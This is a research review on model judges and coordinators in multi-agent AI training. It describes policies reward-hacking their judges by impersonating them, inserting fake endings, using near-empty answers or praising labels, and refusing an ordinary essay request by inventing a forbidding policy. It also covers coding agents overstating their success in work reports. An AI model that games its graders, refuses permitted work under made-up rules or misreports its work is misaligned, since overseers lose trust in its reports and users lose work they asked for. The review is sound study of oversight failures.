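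To test whether the judges caused the lack of progress, Wang repeated the training recipe but based the reward on the known answer. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points on 500 held-out problems (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judge's reward does explain why this policy hadn't improved. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points (95% interval −1.5 to 5.9), so it might not have improved in such a short run under any reward. But it finished at 32%, about where it began, so the recipe alone doesn't explain why its accuracy fell to 25% with one judge and to 2% with another.

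These results come from one set of easy problems, small models, and judges that give a one-word verdict without reasoning first. Each pairing had only two to four runs.

### Is it the judge's accuracy or the gap that matters?

Researchers disagree about what determines how fast and how far a policy fools its judge. One possibility is the capability gap, meaning how much stronger or weaker the judge is than the policy. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) models the success of oversight as a function of this gap. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) states that reward hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. The other possibility is the judge's own accuracy, regardless of which model it is grading.

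The two accounts differ on what happens when a developer replaces the workers with stronger ones and keeps the same coordinator. If the gap in ability between the workers and the coordinator matters, the coordinator's grades become easier to game. If only the coordinator's accuracy matters, the grades are about as safe as before.

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used larger models than Wang did. They trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on hard mathematics problems, using grades from a frozen, weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as a baseline for their work on debate training. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level, soon passed it, and reached 72.6% before its accuracy began to fall. Training on the known answers instead raised accuracy to 77.3%. Training on the judge's grades therefore improved the policy's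 mathematics somewhat at first, much as in the pattern Gao, Schulman and Hilton described.

The policy then learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. These appeared in about 90% of its answers by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words, the policy hacked it sooner. This result fits the gap account and the other account equally well, because weakening the judge while holding the policy constant both changes the gap and lowers the judge's accuracy.

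Haosen Wang looked for pairings in which the two accounts predict different things. Wang defined the gap as

$$\text{gap} = \operatorname{logit}(\text{judge's AUC}) - \operatorname{logit}(\text{policy's accuracy}),$$

where $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A larger value means that the judge is further ahead of the policy. Before running the later pairings, Wang picked out two comparisons in which the judge with the larger lead was also the less accurate one.

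| Comparison | Policy | Judge | Gap | AUC | Steps until $h$ reached 0.5 | Final $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 2.40 | 0.844 | 26 | 0.82 |
| A | 1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 1.49 | 0.873 | 90 | 0.41 |
| B | 0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.76 | 0.740 | 19 | 0.98 |
| B | 1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.99 | 0.808 | 37 | 0.65 |

In both comparisons, the judge with the larger lead failed sooner than the more accurate judge and ended up accepting more wrong answers. In comparison A, it failed about 3.5 times sooner. If the size of the lead determined how soon a judge failed, the judge with the larger lead should have lasted at least as long as the other.

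The full set of twelve pairings supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. The final fooled fraction has a correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUC (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14) and −0.30 with the gap (−0.80 to 0.34). The judge's AUC appears to be the better predictor, but the interval for the difference between the two correlations just reaches zero. For speed, neither correlation is clearly different from zero.

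More pairings of the same kind would not help much, because the study has only two policies. For each policy, the gap is the judge's rescaled AUC minus a constant, so the two measures rise and fall together. The pairings also share judges and policies, so they carry less information than twelve independent experiments, and the true intervals are wider than the stated ones.

The design also provides little evidence about judges weaker than the policies they grade, the case where the gap account's claim is boldest. Only one judge, Qwen3-0.6B, was smaller than its policy, and it was nearly as capable, solving 58.5% of the held-out problems against the policy's 61%. The policy almost completely fooled both this judge and the larger one that Wang used for comparison. A better test would hold one judge fixed and train a series of policies against it, from much weaker than the judge to much stronger.

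Within each family, the larger judge was harder to fool, but size did not predict much across families. With judges of 7 or 8 billion parameters, the smaller policy reached a fooled fraction of 0.37 against Qwen, 0.67 against Llama and 0.85 against OLMo. Even the most accurate judge ended up accepting about half of all wrong answers. A developer can therefore expect a more accurate judge from the same family to give some protection, but not to stop the hacking.

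The unsettled case matters in practice because some coordinators are much smaller than their workers. If the Conductor's verdicts became the training reward for workers such as GPT-5, the judge would be weaker relative to the model being trained than in any of these experiments.

### Judges that reason before they grade

A judge that writes out its reasoning before giving a score might be harder to fool. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ordinary user requests that have no answer key, such as writing an essay. The researchers used a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as a "gold-standard" judge that scored answers from 0 to 9, and trained smaller judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce its scores. They then trained three policies using the smaller judges' scores as the reward, and had gpt-oss-120b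 score the policies' answers.

Most policies trained with judges that did not reason eventually earned the highest possible grade from their own judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it, and neither did a penalty for drifting away from the original model.

Policies trained against reasoning judges scored well on both measures. Their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. This happened only when the small judge had also learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. The agreement figures below measure how closely each judge matched gpt-oss-120b before being used for training, with 100 meaning perfect agreement.

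| Judge used for training | Agreement | Final scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, reasons, learned from scores only | 85.1 | Low |
| 8B, reasons, learned from scores only | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasons, also learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasons, also learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 89.3 | High |

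Judges' agreement scores on a fixed test set poorly predicted what happened in training. The two 4-billion-parameter judges scored within a point of each other but led to opposite outcomes, and a judge with nearly 90% agreement still allowed hacking. These results limit how far one can generalise from Haosen Wang's correlation between AUC and hacking, which covers untrained judges on one task.

When Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the best-scoring model had learned to refuse requests. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, it replied that platform policy forbade writing essays. It then added text that made its answer appear to have ended, followed by an assessment praising the refusal and an invented policy banning exactly what the user had asked for. They found the same strategy in all of the more than 100 examples they inspected. The gold-standard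 judge treated the invented policy as real and gave the refusals high marks, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions several times to warn against the trick.

The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. In this study, GPT-4.1 judged answers on the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2 by comparing each with another model's answer. The refusing policy, built on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, scored 89.6% on the creative-writing questions, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder questions, but a version trained with a judge that compares pairs of answers scored 86.2% on them. Policies built on the other two starting models scored lower on the benchmark.

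A likely explanation is that the small judge picked up gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so a policy that learned to fool the small judge also learned to fool the large one. The experiment doesn't test this directly, but it does show that a higher score from a stronger judge is weak evidence of quality if the two judges share weaknesses. A developer who checks a coordinator's grades with a larger model that helped train the coordinator would have the same problem.

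### Answers with almost nothing in them

A model judge can fail even when it has the reference answer and only has to check whether the policy's answer matches it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed this problem when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy's answers had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens and contained no attempt at a solution, yet the judge kept rewarding them.

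They then gave ten near-empty answers to a range of judges on five sets of questions. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters accepted 81% of them on average, and Qwen2.5 with 72 billion accepted 67%. The commercial models did better. GPT-4o accepted 15%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12% and OpenAI's o1 6%. Within the Qwen2.5 family, mid-sized judges with 7 to 14 billion parameters made few such errors and judged ordinary answers well, while the largest judges were worse.

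Having the judge reason first and taking a majority vote over five verdicts cut the 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge's error rate on general questions from 51% to 5%, but raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's error rate on GSM8K from 13% to 88%. Removing the question from the judge's instructions, so that it saw only the two answers to compare, worked better on mathematics, but a coordinator without a reference answer cannot do this.

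Zhao and colleagues also retrained two judges on 20,000 extra examples of opening sentences with no content, all marked wrong. These judges accepted less than 1% of the ten test answers on average and graded normal answers as well as before. Later work found the protection narrower than this suggests. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) searched automatically for a wider range of short inputs that flip a judge's verdict. A judge retrained with Zhao and colleagues' recipe still accepted 15% of the inputs it had not seen, and one retrained on the wider range accepted 10%.

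A judge that wrongly accepts 10% of contentless answers may be tolerable for grading a fixed set of answers, but a policy trained against it can learn to exploit those errors. Which weakness the policy finds depends partly on what it happens to write, and *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tries to predict this before training starts.

### What carries over to new questions

The damage would be limited to the training questions if training only taught a policy to repeat particular wrong answers. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) found that this is partly true. In 814 training runs, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were taught to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected answer earned 0, and "I don't know" earned 0.5.

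When a lenient judge rewarded a wrong answer, the policy memorised the answer for that one question. On the training questions, a judge accepted its own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was 3 points.

The form of an answer did carry over to new questions, where the policy gave longer answers in all eight runs in which the grader favoured length. This probably explains why Haosen Wang's policies fooled their judges on problems they had never trained on. A layout that makes a solution look finished can be used on any problem, unlike a fact about one question. Gupta and Joshi report a related result for a policy trained against a model that scores each step of the reasoning. Rephrasing the policy's answers removed 43% of its gain in reward.

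A policy can also learn a judge's mistaken rejections and extend them to new questions. One strict judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. On questions outside the training set, the Llama policy trained on its verdicts then said "I don't know" to 98% of the former capitals it had known. When Yue and Vance blocked it from saying "I don't know", it correctly named 94% of the capitals it had refused, so training had not removed the knowledge. In a separate test with a less strict grader, they set only those twelve verdicts by hand, and the refusal rate rose from 5% to 90%. The policy's overall accuracy and refusal rate did not reveal the problem.

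In the bus example, training could well teach the cost worker to cite a real tender document for any figure, though probably not to repeat one invented price. If the coordinator regularly marked down honest reports that no recent price exists, the worker might stop writing them after a few low grades.

### When the judge is a coordinator

These errors matter even when a coordinator doesn't train its workers. Zhou had a small Qwen3 model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and then judge them, while hidden tests measured whether the programs worked. With one program per problem, the judge's acceptance rate was 20 percentage points above the true pass rate. When the judge could choose its favourite from all 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%. A coordinator makes the same kind of selection when it gives several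 workers the same task and keeps the draft it rates highest.

Coordinators also often see less of the work than these judges did. In the GSM8K experiments, the judge had the whole solution and could have caught the mistake by adding 5, 8 and 28. A coordinator often receives only a worker's summary of what it did, and can't tell from the summary, however carefully it reads, that the tender document lacks the price. It can find out by opening the document, but each check takes time and tokens.

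Summaries by current agents are often wrong before anyone trains on them. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports that coding agents had written for developers in real projects, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In one conversation from the same collection, an agent said it had fixed a database by making sure the missing tables would exist, but its code discarded every instruction that would have created them. The agent discovered this only after the user restarted the server and got the same errors.

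Yang and colleagues also analysed 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected when users challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated its success. The agents were reporting to people, and the study didn't train them on anyone's verdict, but the figures suggest that a coordinator would receive many overstated reports. If it grades confident reports of success above honest reports of partial failure without checking either, training will make the confident reports more common whether or not the work improves.

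Yang and colleagues cite a similar case from training, Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model learned to predict what an agent's tools would return. The model began adding assurances of success to the predicted results, and the judge's scores went up without any gain in accuracy.

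## Do model judges favour work that resembles their own?

Many model judges favour work that resembles their own, but the effect is usually modest, and some models mark their own work down. The wording of the work appears to matter more than the name attached to it. Most of the evidence comes from judges that score finished work and don't use it afterwards. Two studies look at coordinators choosing between workers, but neither trains the workers on the coordinator's grades.

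### When does a preference count as bias?

Suppose the council's coordinator receives two drafts on how far electric buses run in winter, one from a worker that runs on the coordinator's own model and one from a worker that runs on a competitor's. If the coordinator picks its own model's draft, it may be favouring familiar writing, or the draft may be better. A model that writes better than its rivals should pick its own work most of the time, so a high rate of picking its own work is weak evidence of bias.

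*Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used outside judges to tell these cases apart. Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and GPT-3.5 each summarised 1,000 news articles, and Llama then chose between the two summaries of each article. Three models from other families (Phi-4, DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) judged the same pairs, and their majority vote served as a proxy for true quality. The numbers below are made up to illustrate the comparison.

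| | Outside judges prefer Llama's summary | Outside judges prefer GPT-3.5's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Llama picks its own | 45 | 15 |
| Llama picks GPT-3.5's | 5 | 35 |

Llama picks its own summary 60 times out of 100, and the outside judges agree with 45 of those choices. Barzdukas and colleagues call only the other 15 illegitimate self-preference. On their own, these 15 don't prove bias, because every judge makes mistakes. But an impartial judge would err about equally often in both directions, and Llama makes 15 errors in favour of its own summaries and only 5 against them.

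Outside judges have their own preferences. If they score down a style that readers find clear, a model judge that rightly favours that style will look biased. On tasks with known answers, researchers can avoid this problem by comparing the model judge's grades with the answers instead.

### Choosing between equally good answers

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to remove differences in quality before measuring self-preference. Twenty models answered the same 100 everyday requests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each of the twenty models then chose between its own answer and an equal one from another model. It made every choice twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and the researchers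 counted the choice only if it was the same both times.

The measure of self-preference is

$$\beta = \rho - \rho_0,$$

where $\rho$ is the share of pairs in which the judge picked its own answer both times. The baseline $\rho_0$ comes from pairs of other models' answers. The researchers designate one answer in each pair and count how often the judge picks it both times. Either answer can be the designated one, so $\rho_0$ is about half the share of pairs on which the judge sticks to its choice.

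| Judge | Picks own answer ($\rho$) | Baseline ($\rho_0$) | Difference in points ($\beta$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | −0.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −15.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear lean. A result near zero doesn't always mean the judge is fair. The small Llama model changed its choice almost every time the order of the answers changed, so it had hardly any preferences to measure.

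Models that judged quality well could still be biased. Thirteen of the models picked the better answer at least 80% of the time when the two differed clearly in quality. Of these, six favoured their own answers by more than eight points, four were biased against their own answers by more than eight, and three fell in between.

In Yang and colleagues' formula, subtracting the baseline doesn't remove a judge's general taste in style, although they argue that it does. A judge that likes bullet points and writes in them will often pick its own answers, which raises $\rho$. Among other models' answers, its taste helps the designated answer as often as it hurts it, so $\rho_0$ stays the same. The measure therefore reflects a preference for answers that resemble the judge's own as well as a preference for its own answers as such.

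The equal ratings are also uncertain. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on average when scoring the same answer, about twice the gap that the researchers treated as negligible. Three human experts judged which answers were equal in a set of deliberately difficult cases, and their verdicts matched the automatic ones 79.8% of the time. If GPT-5 and Gemini both underrated one model's answers, that model would look biased when it rightly preferred its own.

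### Scoring one piece of work at a time

Two other studies asked judges for scores instead of choices, and in both of them every judge leaned towards itself.

Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, had seven models handle complaints from simulated customers of airlines, hotels, shops and similar businesses. Four judges scored the conversations for how well the agent treated the customer, ran the process and settled the complaint. Some judges are more generous than others, so the researchers first converted each judge's scores to standard deviations from that judge's own average. A judge's advantage for a conversation is its converted score minus the mean of the other three judges' converted scores:

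$$d_{ij} = z_{ij} - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k \neq j} z_{ik},$$

where $z_{ij}$ is judge $j$'s converted score for conversation $i$. The table gives the average advantage for the four models that also served as judges.

| Judge | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | **+0.15** | +0.13 | −0.18 | −0.19 |
| GPT-5 | +0.07 | **+0.09** | +0.03 | −0.06 |
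| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.19 | −0.22 | **+0.27** | +0.07 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.11 | **+0.19** |

Each of the four judges gave its largest advantage to its own model, and all four advantages were statistically significant. By chance, a given judge would favour its own model most one time in seven.

The comparison is with other judges, though, not with true quality, and the evidence of bias looks stronger in some of the four cases than in others. DeepSeek scored GPT-5 above the other judges' scores by almost as much as it did itself. Since all four judges ranked GPT-5 and DeepSeek as the two best agents, DeepSeek may have been better at recognising good service. That explanation fits Llama less well, because it scored itself higher than the other judges did, although they placed it in the lower half, and marked down the two strongest agents.

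Ng and colleagues' data mostly show a preference for the judge's own model, although they describe the effect as a preference for the judge's own model family. GPT-5 was the only judge with older models from its family among the agents. It scored GPT-4o about the same as the other judges did (+0.03) and GPT-4o mini lower than they did (−0.12).

These biases were too small to change the ranking much. Even DeepSeek ranked GPT-5 above itself when judging. A bias of a quarter of a standard deviation matters more when a coordinator is choosing between two drafts of similar quality.

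Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, found the same pattern with image captions. Twelve models that can read images wrote captions for 4,500 pictures and scored one another's work, producing about 1.3 million scores. All twelve favoured their own captions, even after the researchers adjusted for each judge's generosity and the quality of each model's captions. InternVL2.5-8B had the highest self-preference score, at 3.02, and the maximum possible with twelve judges is only a little above 3. This means almost no other judge shared its opinion of its captions. The score doesn't show how many points the model added to its own captions, because the adjustment puts small and large disagreements on the same scale.

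Llama 3.3 70B had the strongest self-preference of the four judges in the complaint study, but in the comparison by Yang and colleagues it was among the three models most biased against their own answers when choosing between equal ones. Self-preference therefore depends on the task, on how the judge reports its verdict, or on both, so a developer would have to measure it on the coordinator's own job rather than look it up for the model.

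### Does the name matter, or the text?

A judge can notice an author's name or writing style. In *Structured but Fragile*, Malacaria and Zhang (2026) tested only the effect of names. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok each planned how to defend computer networks on a limited budget, in 27 combinations of network and budget. The four models then rated the plans on a six-point scale from "very bad" to "excellent", first with the authors' names hidden and then with false names. Claude, for example, rated ChatGPT's plan under the name "Claude".

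| Judge | Average change when another model's plan carried the judge's name |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | +0.33 |
| Claude | +0.11 |
| Gemini | −0.26 |
| Grok | −0.19 |
| All four | 0.0 |

The median change was zero for every judge. The paper's introduction mentions moderate self-preference, but the section reporting this test concludes that the effect may not exist in this group of judges. With 27 ratings per judge, the test could have missed a small effect in any one judge.

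This result is compatible with the complaint study. Suppose that a judge's score is the sum of three parts,

$$s = q + t + n,$$

where $q$ is the quality of the work, $t$ is the judge's reaction to the way it is written and $n$ is its reaction to the name. Malacaria and Zhang changed the name and left the plan alone, so $q$ and $t$ cancel and only $n$ remains. It averaged zero. Ng and colleagues compared several judges' scores for the same conversation, which removes $q$ as far as the other judges are right about it. What remains includes $t$, because a conversation keeps its author's style whether or not a name is attached.

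The security plans also gave the judges little style to react to, since each was a list of protective measures. Even so, Gemini and Grok rated their own plans slightly above the other models' when the names were hidden. This may be because a model that considers a measure important will include it when planning and reward it when judging.

Judges responded to labels that praised the work. When Malacaria and Zhang labelled a deliberately poor plan "optimal defender", its average rating rose from 1.76 to 3.44. The optimal plan averaged 4.82 without a label, and the mislabelled plan beat it in 26% of comparisons. When the instructions asked for numerical scores and no longer mentioned reducing risk, that share rose to 71%. A worker that describes its own draft as thorough and fully checked could benefit in the same way, whichever model it runs on.

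### Why would a judge prefer its own text?

One explanation is that models recognise their own writing. Barzdukas and colleagues summarise earlier work by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, who found that models could identify their own text and that the models better at this favoured their own text more. Fine-tuning strengthened both tendencies, which suggests that one causes the other, although fine-tuning can change many things in a model at once. The false-name experiment counts against a simple version of this explanation, in which believing "I wrote this" is enough for a judge to raise a score, because labelling text as the judge's own did not raise its score.

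Another explanation is that judges favour text they can easily predict. A language model writes by choosing words to which it assigns high probability, so it also assigns high probability to its own text when judging it. Koyama and colleagues cite earlier evidence that judges overrate such text. If this explanation is right, a judge doesn't need to recognise its own work to favour it, and it should also favour other models whose writing it can easily predict.

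The results from Yang and colleagues fit this explanation poorly. Their models wrote with randomness turned off, so each took the most probable next word at every step. A model's own answers should therefore have been about as predictable to it as text can be, and nearly all twenty models should have favoured themselves, but nine did the opposite. Predictability could still be part of the cause, because text that is probable when a model answers a question may be less probable inside a judging prompt.

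Shared training data might explain why some judges favour models from their own family. Koyama and colleagues found that models in certain families, such as LLaVA, favour each other, and suggest that this comes from overlapping training examples and reused components. They didn't test this by changing the data.

Malacaria and Zhang found a case where the judges' shared background knowledge probably mattered. In a scenario about stolen payment cards, all the judges ranked Gemini's plan highest because it used a form of encryption that experts widely recommend, although it did not optimally cover the attack paths in the given network. The effect disappeared when the judges chose verbal labels instead of giving numbers.

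Nobody has yet separated these causes in one experiment. A researcher could compare a judge's scores for its own text with its scores for other models' text that is equally predictable to it. If the preference disappeared, predictability would explain it; otherwise, recognition or shared beliefs would be more likely.

### When the judge's data trained the worker

Yang and colleagues mention a related problem called preference leakage, a term from a 2025 paper by Li and colleagues. It arises when a judge grades a model that was trained on the judge's output. Suppose the developers of the bus system use the coordinator to write thousands of sample reports and train a small, cheap worker on them. The worker may then write like the coordinator, even if another company built its base model. Hiding names wouldn't help, and neither would barring the coordinator from grading its own drafts.

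A fair test would need two judges, A and B, and two copies of one worker model. One copy, $a$, trains on A's output and the other, $b$, on B's. If $s_A(a)$ is the average score that judge A gives to worker $a$, the leakage is

$$L = \big[s_A(a) - s_A(b)\big] - \big[s_B(a) - s_B(b)\big].$$

If A's data simply made a better worker, both judges would prefer $a$ by the same amount and $L$ would be zero. A positive $L$ would mean that each judge favours the worker trained on its own output, beyond any difference in quality.

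GRPO subtracts the group's average grade, so if the coordinator's favouritism adds the same bonus to all of a worker's attempts, the bonus cancels out in training. But if attempts that sound more like the coordinator earn a larger bonus, training rewards the worker for imitating it. A uniform bonus still matters when the coordinator accepts every draft above a fixed mark, because more weak drafts from favoured workers will pass.

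### Do coordinators give more work to their relatives?

A coordinator can also show favouritism when it chooses who gets the work, before there is anything to grade. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* using TrustFork, a benchmark released in September 2026. In each of its 1,890 tasks, a coordinator directs four workers, one of which has a harmful goal. The coordinator sees a label for each worker, such as its model name or whether it belongs to the coordinator's model family, but the label may be false or missing. They tested eight coordinators, some in several harnesses (the programs that connect a coordinator to its workers and tools).

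In the mixed teams, the worker from the coordinator's true family received roughly 45% of the tasks, compared with an even share of 25%. This may overstate the coordinators' preference for their own family. Mao and colleagues list the family member first in both kinds of mixed team, and if the coordinators saw the workers in that order, some may have called the first one for that reason. The figure also doesn't show whether that worker's performance justified the extra tasks.

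Reversing the family labels greatly changed which responses coordinators obtained. They obtained the harmful worker's risky response in 25.9% of tasks with true labels and in 74.6% with reversed labels. Later decisions changed less, with the risky response determining what the system did in 18.1% of tasks with true labels and 25.3% with reversed labels.

Mao and colleagues attribute these changes to the labels, but in their examples the team of workers changes along with the label, so part of the difference may come from the team. Not all of the examples show trust in supposed relatives. In one, a harmful worker gained access after the benchmark presented it as an outsider.

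Coordinators also responded more to corrections from workers outside their own model family, the opposite of what a simple bias towards their own family would predict. When a worker from the same family corrected the risky response, the coordinator still preferred the risky response in 24.0% of tasks, compared with 3.3% when the correction came from another family.

Su and colleagues ran a smaller test before training their ToolOrchestra coordinator. They gave two untrained coordinators, GPT-5 and Qwen3-8B, 300 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems, and told them to get the best results at the lowest cost. Each could call GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and two Qwen models. GPT-5 called itself or GPT-5-mini 98% of the time, while Qwen3-8B called GPT-5 73% of the time.

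The paper's appendix swaps the labels for these results, though its introduction is correct. The appendix describes Qwen's reliance on GPT-5 as "self-enhancement bias", a model's preference for its own variants, and GPT-5's use of its own family as "other-enhancement bias". Alibaba makes Qwen and OpenAI makes GPT-5, so only GPT-5 was favouring its own family.

The pilot can't show whether GPT-5's choices were justified, because models related to it may have been the best available. The main experiment gives some evidence on this because it used questions with known answers and a wider choice of models. The table's call counts are averages per question over three benchmarks, and its costs are averages over two.

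| Coordinator | Calls to GPT-5 | Calls to GPT-5-mini | Calls to Llama 3.3 70B | Score on Humanity's Last Exam | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.7 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 21.2% | 17.8¢ |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.8 | 0.0 | 4.8 | 19.7% | 19.7¢ |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 30.6% | 27.6¢ |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 34.6% | 52.5¢ |
| Orchestrator-8B, after training | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 37.1% | 9.2¢ |

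GPT-5 scored 35.1% with only search and a program for running code, so being able to call other models lowered its score. Llama called itself more than twice as often as it called GPT-5, and finished 11 points behind Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model that relied on GPT-5. Both results look like an unwarranted preference for models from the coordinator's own family, but cost is another possible reason, because GPT-5-mini and Llama are cheaper than GPT-5 and the coordinators had instructions to save money. Swapping the names of the models would help separate the two explanations, but Su and colleagues didn't try it.

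### What reduces self-preference?

Hiding names is the simplest remedy, but it removes only the bias that depends on names. Mao and colleagues compared it with two other defences, using Minimax-M3 as the coordinator. One certified that the names were genuine, and the other required a check before any worker changed anything. The table shows how much harm remained at the end of the tasks, and higher scores mean more harm.

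| Defence | OpenCode harness | OpenClaw harness | Pi harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| Names hidden | 18.1 | 14.4 | 22.1 |
| Names certified | 24.1 | 16.9 | 23.4 |
| Check before action | 17.3 | 17.7 | 21.6 |

Hiding names improved 20 of the 24 scores that Mao and colleagues tracked, including how often the coordinator overlooked a risk. But final harm fell in only one of the three harnesses. Certifying names increased harm in all three, perhaps because it made coordinators trust the names more without giving them any information about the work. The required check helped more in OpenCode and Pi than in OpenClaw, where coordinators seldom received a safer response to compare. In OpenCode, the check also increased the time per task from 153 to 341 seconds.

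Other remedies change how the judge reaches its verdict. Yang and colleagues had four strongly biased models compare answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority verdict. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average. It fell by 69.9% in one of the models, LongCat, and by an average of 10% to 19% in the other three, depending on how one calculates the overall figure. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning first sometimes made the bias slightly worse. Koyama and colleagues reduced the bias by combining the scores of several models, which works less well if the models make the same mistakes.

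Barzdukas and colleagues tried to correct the judge from the inside with activation steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to a model's internal state while it works. In one version, they recorded the state of Llama 3.1 during biased and unbiased choices and used the difference between the averages,

$$v = \bar h_{\text{unbiased}} - \bar h_{\text{biased}}.$$

They compared steering to both a written reminder about self-preference and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs. The table shows how often each method reversed Llama's original choice. A good correction would reverse only the unjustified choices.

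| Method | Unjustified choices of its own summary | Justified choices of its own summary | Justified choices of the other summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering by average difference, names hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Steering by optimisation, names hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| DPO | 49% | 11% | 8% |

Steering by average difference reversed nearly all of Llama's choices of its own summary, whether or not they were justified, and left most of its other choices alone. It seems to have made the judge pick the other summary rather than recognise bias. DPO corrected only half of the unjustified choices but did much less damage. The reminder corrected none. The paper also reports that the reminder reversed every justified choice of Llama's own summary. This is odd enough that some of the figures for side effects may be wrong. All these results come from one small judge and one kind of task.

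Training a coordinator on results can correct its choice of workers. Su and colleagues' Orchestrator-8B began as Qwen3-8B, which sent most of its work to GPT-5. During training, its reward fell when relying on one model for everything led to mistakes or wasted money. After training, it divided its calls among GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-32B, and had the highest score and the lowest cost in the table above. Su and colleagues measured which models it called but did not measure whether it graded their answers fairly.

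## When does it pay a worker to imitate its coordinator?

A worker gains by imitating its coordinator when the coordinator grades drafts against its own opinion and the worker can guess that opinion. This can happen whenever the coordinator has no better standard than its own estimate, even if it doesn't favour its own writing. The clearest account comes from an economic model of employees and supervisors. The relevant experiments with language models use simpler arrangements, mostly one model and one judge, and none trains workers on grades from the coordinator that uses their work.

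### The yes-men model

In *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), Canice Prendergast analysed firms that pay workers according to a supervisor's subjective evaluation. The firm needs an estimate of something uncertain, such as the value of a project. The worker can get better information by working harder, but effort is unpleasant and the supervisor can't observe it, so a flat wage gives the worker no reason to try.

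If nobody ever learns the truth, the worker's report can be checked only against the supervisor's own estimate. In the model, as summarised in *Information Sharing and Incentives in Organizations* (de Bettignies and Zabojnik, 2013), the worker earns the reward when the report is close enough to that estimate. This encourages effort, because two good estimates of the same thing tend to agree. But a worker who has some idea of what the supervisor thinks can also get closer by shading the report towards it, and the supervisor then learns less of what the worker found.

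Prendergast shows that the incentive to conform causes losses even when workers don't mind risk. It is also likely to make decisions more centralised. A firm may do better to drop incentive pay, accepting less effort in return for honest reports. Kimi's Agent Swarm keeps its workers frozen during training, which resembles paying a flat wage, although Moonshot froze them for a different reason.

### A worked example

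Let $\theta$ be the amount by which the price of an electric bus differs from its usual level, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The worker's research produces a signal $x$, and the coordinator has its own signal $c$, each equal to $\theta$ plus noise. The worker also gets a hint about the coordinator's opinion, $h$, which equals $c$ plus noise. The noise terms are independent and normal, each with variance 1.

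Without the hint, $x/2$ is the best estimate of both the truth and the coordinator's signal. A worker that wants the highest grade therefore has no reason to report anything other than its best estimate of the truth.

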